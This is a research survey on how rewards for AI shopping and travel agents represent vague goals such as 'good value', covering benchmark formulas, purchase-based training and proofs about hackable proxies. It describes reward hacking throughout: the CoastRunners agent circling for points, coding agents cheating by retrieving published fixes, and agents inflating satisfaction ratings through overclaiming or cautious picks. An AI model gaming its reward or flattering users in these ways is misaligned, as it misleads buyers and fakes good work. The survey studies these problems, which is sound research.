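# Reward design for AI agents with vague user goals, and the risk of optimising satisfaction scores

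## Vague requests, rewards and satisfaction scores

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that takes several steps on a person's behalf, such as searching, asking questions, comparing options and sometimes buying. People give agents goals in everyday words that often leave out what would count as success. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, which needs a numerical reward for how well each attempt went. This reward is hard to choose when the goal is vague. One common solution is to use satisfaction scores, which users give the agent as stars, a thumbs-up or a grade for helpfulness. However, an agent can earn high scores while serving the user badly.

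Suppose a user asks an agent for "a good-value laptop for travel". The request doesn't include a budget or how much more the user would pay for better quality. It also leaves out the user's tolerance for risk. Some buyers, but not all, would accept a one-in-ten chance of trouble to get a refurbished machine at half the price. The time horizon is missing too, and the best buy for one trip may be a poor buy over five years. Even "good value" can mean the lowest price or the most quality for the money, depending on the shopper.

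Shopping agents already in use fill such gaps partly by asking and partly by guessing. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) announces an agent that asks about budget, who the item is for and which features matter. According to OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT may focus on other things if the user mentions no price. A "Budget-friendly" label might mean that reviewers often mention good value, rather than that the item has the lowest price.

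### What missing information costs

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents handle ambiguous or incomplete requests. Each of its 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio, had one complete version and six in which a goal, some context or a constraint was ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted them, each in four different harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools). Unclear goals cut the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points, in part because some agents stopped to ask a question and the experiment supplied no answer. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points, but compliance with those constraints fell by 73 points. The constraints were rules about permitted actions and access, so the figures do not carry over to shopping, where a similar failure would be an agent buying a laptop for more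 than the user would have agreed to pay.

Asking more questions often fails to clarify a vague request because users don't know the answers. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, borrow a distinction from economics between three kinds of product feature. People can state a preference about a *search* feature, such as price, when asked. They need to see examples before they know what they want from an *experience* feature, and they need an explanation before they can judge a *credence* feature. For a laptop, the feel of the keyboard is probably an experience feature, and the type of display panel is probably a credence feature.

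In a study of 25 people imagining they were shopping for a sweater, every participant asked for examples or an explanation on at least one of ten features. Participants then stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Saracay and colleagues also built a benchmark with simulated shoppers who start out knowing only some of their preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when given the full list of preferences at the start. After five turns of conversation with a simulated shopper, it and the shopper together arrived at the right item 27.6% of the time. The agents could search well enough, but they taught the shoppers too little to recognise the right item in the final report, and sometimes described the products too poorly.

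Preferences also differ in how firm they are. *AcCoRD* (2026), a set of tests of how agents work with users, includes "soft" preferences. An agent that misses one earns a reduced reward rather than zero. For example, a traveller might want a laptop under 1.2 kilograms but still be happy with 1.3. Someone has to decide how much to reduce the reward for the extra 100 grams, without any guidance from the request.

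### How a reward trains an agent

In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a request and makes an attempt, which includes the searches it runs, the questions it asks and the laptop it recommends. Some procedure converts the attempt into a number. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) writes the request as *x*, the response as *y* and the reward as *r*(*x*, *y*). The goal of training is to find the behaviour with the highest average *r*, so *r* has to reflect whatever the developer cares about. If *r* ignores battery life, for example, training won't favour laptops with good batteries.

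For some tasks *r* is easy to find, because a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run code against tests. Open-ended jobs "come with no reward", as *Reward Engine* (2026) puts it, because many different results would be acceptable. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics (lists of criteria for a person or a model to score), concludes that automatic checking fails for the vast majority of real-world tasks. A laptop recommendation is one of them, because no program can look up whether the laptop was good value for this traveller.

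Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) avoids the problem by learning the reward from people's judgments. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method to such hard-to-specify problems and divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next they collect people's preferences between responses and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally they run reinforcement learning on the first model, using the reward model's scores as the reward.

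The usual formula for the second step is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two responses have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. If A's reward is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73%, and if it is higher by 3, to 95%. Training picks the rewards that best fit the raters' choices, so the rewards summarise which pieces of text raters preferred when comparing two at a time. If a rater preferred the response that promised an all-day battery, its reward goes up, whether or not the battery lasts all day.

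Because reward models are imperfect, developers usually add a penalty that grows as the trained model's behaviour moves away from that of the original. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty the model may drift and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The penalty limits how far training can optimise a bad reward, but it doesn't correct the reward itself.

A reward of this kind is a proxy reward, meaning it stands in for what the designer or user wants and matches it imperfectly. Lambert calls the RLHF signal "at best a proxy objective". *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report on training coding agents by Alibaba's Qwen Team, extends this point to tests, rubrics and reward models. One reason it gives is that people often cannot state everything they expect until a bad result shows them what they left out. A vague goal therefore makes a proxy unavoidable, but the designer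 still has plenty of choice about which one to use.

### True utility and the timing of a rating

All these proxies stand in for true utility, which is how good the result is for the user, whether or not anyone measures it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the sum of how well things go for the user after the conversation ends, with later moments counting for less. The paper uses a simpler measure in its simulated shops. A user who buys nothing gets 0, and one who buys a product that fails their requirement gets −1. Otherwise, utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the user paid. Someone who pays $1,000 when the cheapest suitable laptop costs $800 gets 0.8. This measure works only because the experimenters wrote down the user's requirement in advance, whereas a vague request leaves it unstated.

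A user can give a satisfaction score before or after finding out how the choice went. In an immediate rating, the user can only predict how the laptop will perform, based largely on what the agent has just told them. Liang and colleagues single out the weakness that the agent can raise this score by making the user more optimistic, with no change to the product. A hindsight rating comes after the user has seen the outcome, or a simulation of it. The agent's description then affects the rating less, because the user can compare it with the outcome.

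Even a rating given a year later can miss part of the loss, because a traveller who is content with a dull, reliable laptop may never learn that a much better one cost the same.

The delay between advice and outcome also varies by task, which helps to explain why researchers disagree about user feedback. The Qwen Team calls users "the most faithful verifiers" and reports that training on their feedback raised a coding model's score on one private benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%. But a programmer can often run the code within minutes, and 56.6% of the reasons for negative feedback in the team's data were execution errors, so those ratings already reflect some knowledge of the outcome. For shopping, *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) describes training that uses purchases and shoppers' comments during the conversation as the reward, and it treats purchases as reliable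 supervision. Purchases are good evidence of what persuaded people to buy, but they happen before the buyer has used the product. Returns or later regret would be better evidence of its value.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that fail to raise true utility, or that lower it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) named it as one of five practical research problems and listed several sources, including "abstract rewards". The paper argued that sophisticated rewards would have to refer to abstract concepts, which a neural network might have to learn from data, and that a learned reward can give absurdly high scores to some unusual inputs. "Good value" is one such abstract concept. The paper also cited Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target.

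The same paper came close to distinguishing between immediate and hindsight ratings. In its running example of an office-cleaning robot, the designer wants to know how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. But the designer has to train the robot on something easier to obtain, such as whether the user seems happy on first seeing the office.

The classic example, from the same year, is OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players understand that the aim is to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect racing ability. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but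 still scored about 20% more than human players on average. Anyone watching the agent could see that it had failed, but a user reading a confident laptop recommendation has no comparable way to see a failure.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that such cases follow a general pattern, which begins when designers compress a many-sided goal into one score. Very different behaviours then receive the same score, and training favours whichever is easiest to produce. An accurate laptop recommendation and a flattering one may both earn five stars, but the flattering one is easier because the agent doesn't have to find a better laptop. This hypothesis does not rule out that some hacks can be fixed. In the Qwen Team's software tasks, agents at first passed 28.57% of the problems by cheating, for instance by retrieving the published fix. With a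 filter for badly specified tasks and a monitor on the agents' behaviour, the figure fell to 0.56%. That monitor could check a log of commands for known shortcuts, whereas one meant to catch exaggerated sales pitches would need reliable facts about the product and some idea of what the user needed.

### Three claims to test

Research on this subject bears on three separate claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

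- **Vague goals get turned into narrow proxies.** OpenAI evaluates its shopping agent by "product accuracy", the percentage of recommended products that meet the user's requirements, such as price, colour and material. That suits one of the company's own sample requests, for a gaming laptop under $1,000 with a screen of more than 15 inches. "Good value" gives such a measure almost nothing to check. OpenAI presents product accuracy as a test and does not say whether it also served as the training reward.
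- **An agent can raise its satisfaction scores by overclaiming or by caution.** Overclaiming means describing an option as better than it is. A cautious option is one that is unlikely to disappoint but is worse on average than another available choice, such as a familiar mid-range laptop that nobody hates. Caution need not involve a single false statement, so a check for honesty would miss it.
- **Rewards built for one task fail in others.** OpenAI raised this possibility in the boat-race article. An agent that had learned from many racing games that leaving the road costs little might carry the lesson into a setting where leaving the road is a disaster.

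The evidence includes published reward formulas, which show what designers decided to count, and mathematical results, which establish when a higher proxy score can go with a worse outcome, under assumptions that a real shop may not meet. Training experiments can track both satisfaction and outcomes as an agent learns, which makes them the best evidence about cause, but many use a user simulator (a language model playing the customer) instead of a person. Product updates and field experiments supply ratings from real users, often with no record of how their choices turned out. Some studies apply a reward, or an agent trained on it, to a new task. Others replace immediate ratings with a different signal and measure whether users end up better off.

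## How shopping and travel agents' reward formulas express a vague goal

Researchers who build training environments for shopping agents must define a good purchase. Most start from a particular product, list some of its properties and produce a request that mentions or hints at them. The agent then earns reward for buying something that fits the list. This makes the reward easy to compute, but it assumes a shopper who has a definite goal and discloses only part of it. A real person who asks for "a good-value laptop for travel" may not have a definite goal.

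### Counting matched requirements

The formula that later work copied comes from Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, who built a simulated store from 1.18 million Amazon products. They showed crowd workers a product and asked for an instruction that would lead an agent to it. One worker asked for black-and-blue sneakers with puffy soles, good in the rain, for under $90. Behind each instruction is a list that the agent can't see. It contains attributes (here "waterproof" and "soft sole"), options that a buyer selects on the product page (the colour) and a maximum price. The reward is additive:

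reward = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is within the cap) / (attributes required + options required + 1)

The type match is a multiplier that falls when the agent buys the wrong kind of product. Yao and colleagues included it because products as different as butter and plant-based meat might both be "cruelty-free" and come in packs of two. They set the price cap somewhere above the price of the product that the worker had seen, so the cap doesn't reflect how much a shopper would pay for something better, or how pleased they would be to pay less.

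*ShopSimulator* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) uses the same additive formula in a Chinese-language store with about 1.3 million products from Taobao. In some tasks, a language model plays the shopper. It opens with a deliberately vague request, gives details only when asked, and refuses to buy until the agent has all of them. An attribute counts as matched if it appears in the product's attribute list, title or description, so the agent can earn credit for a heavy laptop if the seller described it as "lightweight".

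Wang and colleagues also tried a stricter, multiplicative version:

reward = category match × (attributes matched / attributes required) × (options matched / options required) × (1 if the price is within the cap, otherwise 0)

Here a zero anywhere makes the whole reward zero. A laptop that costs one dollar too much earns nothing, however well it fits otherwise.

### Four laptops under three formulas

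Suppose the traveller's hidden needs are three attributes (low weight, long battery life and USB-C charging), the colour silver and a price of at most $800. The store has four candidates, all laptops, so the category match is 1 for each.

| Laptop | Price | Fit | Additive | Multiplicative | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | $790 | meets every need | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Q | $550 | meets every need | 1 | 1 | 1 |
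| R | $500 | lacks one attribute | 0.8 | 0.67 | −1 |
| S | $520 | wrong colour | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |

The additive formula checks five things, and R and S each meet four, so both get four fifths of the reward. Under the multiplicative formula, R gets two thirds because it has two of the three attributes, while S gets nothing because it lacks the required colour, which is the only option. That difference depends on whether the designer classed colour as an option or an attribute. If colour were a fourth attribute and there were no options, the multiplicative formula would give both R and S three quarters.

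P and Q score the same under both formulas, although Q costs $240 less. A traveller who asked for good value might care a lot about that difference, but the formulas measure good value only by whether the price is under a cap. An agent trained on them gets no extra reward for finding Q once it has found P.

The last column uses the price-ratio utility from Liang and colleagues' simulated shops. Q is the cheapest laptop that meets every need, so P scores 550/790, or 0.70. R and S score −1 because they fail the requirement. This utility fell when Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot on immediate ratings.

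The price ratio separates P from Q, but it gives no credit for quality beyond the requirement. P would still score 0.70 if it had a far better keyboard and lasted three years longer. The −1 penalty also ignores how badly a laptop fails. R gets it for one missing attribute, and a laptop that met none of the requirements would get the same. The penalty also determines how much risk the agent should take. If the agent has only one candidate left, which would score 0.70 if suitable, recommending it beats recommending nothing, which scores 0, only if the chance that it is suitable is above 59%. A traveller who didn't mind returning a laptop might accept a much lower chance.

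### What training on the stricter formula changed

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with each of their two reward formulas in four settings, with or without a conversation and with or without a profile of the shopper. They measured how often the agent bought something that matched the target on every point.

| Setting | Success after additive reward | Success after multiplicative reward |
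|---|---|---|
| Full request at the start | 28.1% | 30.2% |
| Conversation | 18.6% | 22.3% |
| Request plus profile | 33.0% | 38.4% |
| Conversation plus profile | 28.4% | 28.3% |

The paper describes the multiplicative reward as consistently better. Agents trained on it did better on complete success than agents trained on the additive reward in three settings, and equally well in the fourth. More surprisingly, they also got higher *additive* scores in all four settings.

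This is probably because the stricter, multiplicative formula puts more weight on whatever the agent is worst at. In the laptop example, switching from S to Q raises the reward by 0.2 under the additive formula and by 1 under the multiplicative one. Wang and colleagues add that agents trained on the additive reward tend to favour completing the task over accuracy. Their figures only partly support this, since those agents completed purchases more often in the two settings with profiles but less often in the two without.

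This experiment is good evidence about finding a product that fits a hidden specification, but much weaker evidence about value, because a choice like the one between P and Q hardly arises in ShopSimulator. The people who wrote the instructions checked that no similar product fully satisfied each one, so there is normally a single right answer. The price term also had little room to make a difference. In the first setting, the agent trained on the multiplicative reward stayed within the price cap in 85.5% of tasks but matched only 38.4% of the required options.

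The environment's shopper profiles contain some information about attitudes to money, including average spending per order and whether the person responds to promotions. An agent can read these profiles, but neither formula rewards it for spending less when the shopper cares about bargains.

### Partial credit and hidden intent

In January 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that GPT-5 had the highest success rate of the models from 2025 that they tested. Its average additive score was 59.5 out of 100, but it fully succeeded in only 32.7% of tasks. *WebShop* had reported a similar gap in 2022. Its best agent scored 62.4 and succeeded in 28.7% of tasks, while human experts scored 82.1 and succeeded in 59.6%. A crude rule that pasted the instruction into the search box and bought the first result without choosing a colour or size scored 45.6 and succeeded in 9.6% of tasks.

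Part of this gap is expected, because a score that gives credit for near misses can never be lower than one that doesn't. The gap alone therefore doesn't prove reward hacking, but it does show how much reward an agent can get while leaving the shopper with the wrong product.

Results on newer models come from other benchmarks, so they can't show how much agents have improved on ShopSimulator. In *Shopping Companion*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) set tasks that require the agent to find preferences in old conversations, and GPT-5 succeeded in fewer than 70% of them. In *EComAgentBench*, Du, Li and Zhang (2026) tested more recent models on 662 tasks built from real Amazon products.

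EComAgentBench is a test that hides part of what the shopper wants. Each task has about ten requirements. Some are in the request, often only by implication. Others are in a profile that the agent has to open, and the agent can learn the rest only by asking. A question gets a fixed reply if it contains one of several trigger words. Code sets the correct value of every requirement before a language model writes any of the text, and a label records where each requirement was hidden. A failed check therefore shows which requirement the agent missed and where it could have found it.

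GPT-5.4 satisfied 88.1% of the requirements in the request, 69.8% of those in the profile and 70.9% of those it had to ask about. Almost every model opened the profile, so the difficulty was mostly in using the information in it.

The benchmark reports the share of requirements satisfied alongside a strict accuracy, which counts a task only if the agent picks the target product or satisfies every requirement. The two measures disagree about which model is best:

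| Model | Requirements satisfied | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.6% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5 | 76.1% | 39.6% |

Opus failed to finish 15.4% of its tasks, which probably explains much of the reversal, since an unfinished task fails every requirement. Even so, a developer would choose a different model depending on which measure they used. Training with a partial-credit reward would favour an agent that always delivers something roughly right, while training with a strict reward would favour one that is more often exactly right but sometimes delivers nothing.

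*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests travel-planning agents with a simulated traveller who starts with a bare request for, say, a flight and a hotel, and never states a preference outright. For example, a traveller who wants a direct flight mentions a packed schedule. The traveller drops a hint when the agent asks about the right subject, or after several turns without progress. For each part of the trip, the agent scores 1.0 for the most cost-effective option that fits every preference, 0.8 for another option that fits, and 0 for anything else. *UserBench* separately records the share of preferences the traveller revealed during the conversation.

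It was useful to report the score separately from the share of preferences revealed. When models could give only one answer for each part of the trip, GPT-4o had the highest score, 0.329, and 27.3% of the traveller's preferences were revealed. When models could offer several options and only the best one counted, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.710, but the share of preferences revealed fell to 15.1%. Qian and colleagues attribute such gains mostly to guessing and covering many possibilities. GPT-4o dates from 2024, but newer models could show the same problem because it comes from the scoring rule. If the reward depends only on the best item in a list, a model can score well by offering a long list without understanding the traveller. One possible remedy is to reward useful questions directly.

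In all three environments (ShopSimulator, EComAgentBench and UserBench), a complete list of preferences exists before the conversation starts. But Saracay and colleagues' sweater shoppers often had no preference to report until they had seen examples or heard an explanation. An agent can score perfectly at recovering hidden lists and still be poor at helping shoppers like these form preferences.

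### Formulas that give price a larger role

When a formula gives P and Q the same reward, the choice between them depends on the tendencies the model already has. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) measured these tendencies by having 28 language models choose between real New York hotels. On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms averaging $247 a night, while Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model, booked rooms averaging $393. Kireyev also estimated that GPT-5.4 would pay $107 extra for one more point of guest rating on a $250 room, while GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in the same family, would pay $500 extra. Five weak models picked the first hotel listed at least 88% of the time. Kireyev did not train any of these models on the formulas above, so the study doesn't show how such training would affect their tendencies. It does show that models fill in an unspecified preference for price or quality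 in ways the user would have trouble guessing.

Designers can deliberately define a vague goal in several ways. UserBench's scale would give P 0.8 and Q 1.0, if the cheapest suitable laptop counts as the most cost-effective. The bonus depends only on which option is best, so P would get 0.8 whether it cost $790 or $551. *DeepShop* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses explicit instructions instead. Some of its 150 test queries include a sorting preference, such as lowest price, highest user rating or best-selling, and the agent succeeds only if it respects this along with the requested attributes and filters. That works well for a shopper who wants the cheapest item, but one who wants good value would first have to decide which of the website's sorting options comes closest to it.

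The most direct attempt is a "best-value" formula from Huang, Beygi and colleagues (2026), in *MACS*, a system that recommends products from one merchant's catalogue. The system uses the formula to pick a product, and the paper does not use it as a training reward. The formula adds up a price score, the star rating, a small bonus for having many reviews, and a score for technical specifications. The weights depend on what the buyer wants the laptop for:

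| Use | Weight on price | Weight on rating | Weight on specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Student | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Default | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The maximum specification score also depends on the intended use. For gaming, specifications can add at most about 0.35 to the total and price at most 0.15. For a buyer whose purpose is unknown, memory is the only specification that counts and can add at most 0.04, while price can add up to 0.35. So "best value" means strong graphics hardware for the gamer and a low price with good reviews for the other buyer. That is a sensible reading of the phrase, and anyone can inspect the weights and dispute them. But the designers chose the weights, and the paper's evaluation had no human participants who could judge whether the picks were good value.

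The price score also depends on which other laptops appear in the search results, because it runs from 1 for the cheapest to 0 for the most expensive. If the results contain only P and Q, then Q gets 1 and P gets 0. If a $3,000 laptop also appears, P's score rises to 0.90, so the $240 difference between P and Q changes the score by only 0.10. A laptop that expensive can appear in the results when the user's request doesn't include a budget.

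Consumer surplus, a standard measure in economics, avoids both the cap and this dependence on the other search results. It is the most a buyer would have paid, minus the price. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) draws on it to score agents that haggle over prices. If the traveller would pay up to $1,000 for P and $700 for Q, the surplus is $210 on P and $150 on Q, so P is the better buy even though it costs more. None of the three formulas in the laptop example can produce that ranking. But someone has to know the $1,000 and the $700. Researchers can assign such numbers to buyers in a bargaining experiment, but a vague request doesn't contain them, and many shoppers couldn't supply them if asked.

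A reward can also affect how hard an agent looks for a better deal. In an example from *MemoryArena* (2026), GPT-5-mini searched for a gel moisturiser and bought the first result for $19.99, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash kept looking and found a suitable one for $13.45. Some rewards would discourage that extra search. When the task is to find one product, the outcome reward used by Yu and colleagues has no separate price term. They also reward each tool call by the share of the products searched or opened that match the reference product, and average this over all the calls. Opening the reference product's page earns 1, but opening another page for comparison usually earns 0, which lowers the average. They report that this reward made their agent more accurate and cut redundant steps. That is an improvement when a request has one known answer, but when the user asks for "good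 value", some of those steps might be the comparison shopping they wanted.

### What a purchase proves

Instead of writing a list of requirements, a company can look at what people bought. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* does this with logs from JD.com's shopping agent. Its method, LOFA, first selects conversations that ended in a purchase, about 6,300 of them for training. The model reads the conversation and the candidate products, and produces a ranked list of recommendations. Its reward is a standard ranking score called NDCG@10. With a single purchased item, this works out as:

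reward = 1 / log₂(rank of the purchased item + 1)

The model gets a reward of 1 for ranking the purchased item first, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third and 0 if the item isn't in the top ten. A badly formatted answer gets −1. The formula contains no price, attribute or rating, so any trade-off between them has to come from the buyers' choices.

The paper's view that a purchase shows the agent met the user's needs is plausible, because buying costs money and people therefore have more reason to be careful than when they tap a thumbs-up. A purchase can also reveal preferences that nobody put into words. In one of the paper's examples, a shopper looking for a friend's birthday gift buys a box of preserved roses. The untrained model fills the top of its list with skincare and omits the roses, while the trained model ranks them first. An attribute list written in advance could easily have missed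 what made the roses a good gift. After training on purchases, the model ranked the purchased item first in 41.1% of test conversations, up from 26.8%.

That last result shows that the model got better at predicting purchases, but a misled buyer can also buy. Suppose a traveller bought R because the shop's agent wrongly said it charged over USB-C. The price-ratio formula gives that purchase −1, while LOFA's reward gives the model a full point for ranking R first. If the traveller bought P instead, ranking Q first and P second earns 0.63, whether they loved P's keyboard or never saw Q.

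This problem affects LOFA indirectly. The purchases are already in the log during training, so the model can't gain reward by persuading anyone to buy, whereas the chatbot's claims in Liang and colleagues' experiments could change the rating it received. But the logged buyers were talking to a deployed agent, and any errors or exaggerations that influenced them are now part of the data. The LOFA paper suggests updating the model periodically as new logs come in. If the updated agent persuades people to buy, the next round of training will treat those purchases as evidence that it met their needs.

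Keeping only conversations with a purchase introduces another bias. An agent that truthfully told a shopper that nothing in the store was suitable would probably make no sale, so this stage of training would never reward such honesty. LOFA's second stage does learn from conversations without a purchase, using what shoppers said next as a guide to how the previous answer should have changed. To test that stage, the researchers had another language model judge whether a revised answer resolved the shopper's complaint.

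One published example shows that such a judgment doesn't verify the outcome. A shopper wanted an outfit delivered the same day, and the original agent offered sets marked for arrival the next day. The trained model replied that it had filtered for items that could arrive the same day, and the judge marked the problem as resolved. But the new list included sets from NASA MARVEL and PLAYBOY, two brands whose sets the original answer had marked for the next day. They may have been different sets, so only a delivery record could show whether the model's promise was true.

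The problem is smaller for features the buyer can check. A purchase is fairly good evidence about price and colour, which are visible on the page, but weaker evidence about battery life or durability, where the buyer has to rely on the description. The LOFA paper does not estimate how many purchases followed a misleading answer, so the size of the problem on JD.com is unknown.

### A learned judge with criteria

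Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *E-GenRM*, combine purchase data with explicit criteria. They identify the problem of P and Q directly: shopping sites often list several products that meet every stated requirement and differ only in unstated preferences, and a coarse reward can't tell them apart. Their answer is a language model, trained on shopping behaviour from Taobao, that compares two possible responses from a shopping agent. For each task it writes its own list of criteria, gives each one a weight, and scores both responses on each. The response with the higher weighted total wins:

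total = sum over all criteria of (weight × score on that criterion)

Suppose the judge gives P 4 out of 10 for price and 9 for build quality, and gives Q 9 for price and 6 for build quality. With weights of 0.6 on price and 0.4 on quality, P totals 6.0 and Q totals 7.8. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, P totals 8.0 and Q totals 6.6. The weights now define "good value", as they do in MACS, but the judge infers them from the shopper's history instead of looking them up in a table.

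To train the judge, Sun and colleagues collected a month of shopping activity, with an average of 162 events, such as searches and comparisons, before each purchase. They had a language model rewrite this activity as conversations with an agent. At each step, the preferred response is the one consistent with what the shopper did later. At the final step, the preferred response is the product the shopper bought, and the rejected one is a similar product they had considered. Some of the rejected responses are good responses that were deliberately corrupted, for instance by contradicting a product fact, which should help the judge catch overclaiming when it is given the facts.

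The judge is itself rewarded mainly for picking the preferred response, with a smaller reward, weighted at 0.25, for supporting its factual claims with the available evidence. Removing the evidence reward lowered accuracy by about three percentage points in an experiment on a smaller version of the judge. A further round of training that focused on close calls, in which both options met the stated requirements, raised accuracy about five points more than ordinary further training did.

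The finished judge matched human experts on 82.6% of 373 test decisions, and on 87.4% when it could look up product information and reviews. A conventional reward model, which used the same preference data and base model but produced only a single number, matched them on 66.2%. This is the best evidence among these systems that spelling out criteria for each task helps with open-ended shopping requests.

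The agreement figure still depends partly on purchases. The experts saw what the shopper did next before deciding which response was better, so a judge could agree with them by predicting what the shopper would do, even if a misleading product page had influenced it. Checking claims against the available evidence reduces this risk but can't remove it, because the evidence includes product information that may be wrong.

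Sun and colleagues then used the judge to train a shopping agent and tested it on Taobao for 14 days. The user satisfaction rate rose by 2.33 percentage points and the rate of "effective assistance" by 1.39 points. The published results do not include returns or ratings from buyers who had owned their purchase for a while.

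## Theoretical results on when a higher score means a worse outcome

The reward formulas for shopping agents all express good value as a single number. Researchers have proved mathematically when a person's preferences can be represented by a single number, and what can go wrong when an agent maximises a number that represents them badly. These proofs rely on assumptions that a real shopper or training run may not meet.

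### When preferences fit into one reward

Much of reinforcement learning rests on the *reward hypothesis*, Richard Sutton's proposal that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of some numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a person's preferences must be like for this to hold. They considered preferences between histories (records of what happened) and between gambles over histories. A suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. For a shopper comparing laptops P, Q and R, these are:

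- *Completeness*: the shopper prefers P to Q, prefers Q to P, or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: a shopper who likes P at least as much as Q, and Q at least as much as R, also likes P at least as much as R.
- *Independence*: a shopper who prefers P to Q also prefers a coin flip between P and R to a coin flip between Q and R.
- *Continuity*: if Q ranks between P and R, some gamble between P and R is exactly as good as Q.
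- *Temporal indifference*: adding the same earlier step to two histories may weaken the preference between them, but only by a factor that depends on that step.

The first four are the standard axioms of expected-utility theory, and they are enough for a reward that can depend on the whole history, such as one score for a complete conversation. A reward that depends only on the latest step also needs the fifth. Suppose the agent buys a laptop and then a charger. Whether a USB-C charger is the better buy depends on the laptop, so no reward based only on the charger can be right.

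Completeness is the hardest condition for a vague goal to meet. Bowling and colleagues distinguish indifference from having no preference. Laptop P costs $790 and laptop Q costs $550, but P has the better keyboard. A traveller who is indifferent between them would choose Q if its price fell by $10, while one who has never worked out what a keyboard is worth might still be unable to choose. Any reward must assign a number to each laptop, so it represents this second traveller as having already decided. Many of the sweater shoppers started out in a similar position.

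A designer can settle the trade-off instead. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to the case where one party holds the preferences and another learns. They also discuss a self-driving airport taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. If the designer has complete and consistent preferences about that balance, a reward can express them, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the passenger shares them.

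Some firm requirements also fail the conditions. Suppose a company wants the best laptops it can get at an *average* price of at most $800. It can split its purchases evenly between a $600 model and a $1,000 model, but it must reject an $850 model, even if that model's quality is higher than the average quality of the other two. If this choice covers only half the staff and everyone else gets a $500 model, both plans average less than $800 and the $850 model becomes the better choice, a reversal that independence forbids. A cap on each separate purchase, like the one in ShopSimulator, doesn't cause this problem.

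Pooling the ratings of several people can break transitivity even if each person is consistent. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with three responses, in which two thirds of choices favour the first over the second, two thirds favour the second over the third, and two thirds favour the third over the first. Three raters with different rankings can produce this pattern. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, each two-thirds majority requires a reward difference of about 0.69. The three differences would then add up to 2.08, but the differences around a cycle of three rewards always add up to zero. A reward model trained on such data therefore has to misrepresent at least one comparison.

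### Proxies that can never mislead

Suppose that a true reward does exist but the designer has only a proxy for it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising the proxy could make the outcome worse. They compare *policies*, which are rules for what the agent does in each situation. Write J(π) for the average total reward of policy π. The proxy and the true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

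J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In other words, moving from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is *unhackable*.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and earns a fixed reward for each room it cleans. Its policy is a choice of which rooms to clean.

| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy reward | Hackable? | Reversed pair |
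|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone beats bedroom and kitchen by 1 to 0 on the proxy, but loses by 1 to 2 on the true reward |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom beat kitchen by 2 to 1 on the proxy, but lose by 2.5 to 3 on the true reward |

Leaving out one room is harmless in the first row, but leaving out two causes harm in the second. Treating the rooms as equally important is safe unless the kitchen matters more than the other two combined. Skalse and colleagues suggest that omissions are harmless as long as together they don't outweigh any single thing the reward includes. A request for "good value" would rarely meet this condition because it leaves out so much.

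Even the safe proxy in the first row fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans just the attic averages 1 on both rewards. One that cleans the whole house on a random 40% of days and does nothing on the others averages 0.8 on the proxy and 1.2 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the two robots in the wrong order.

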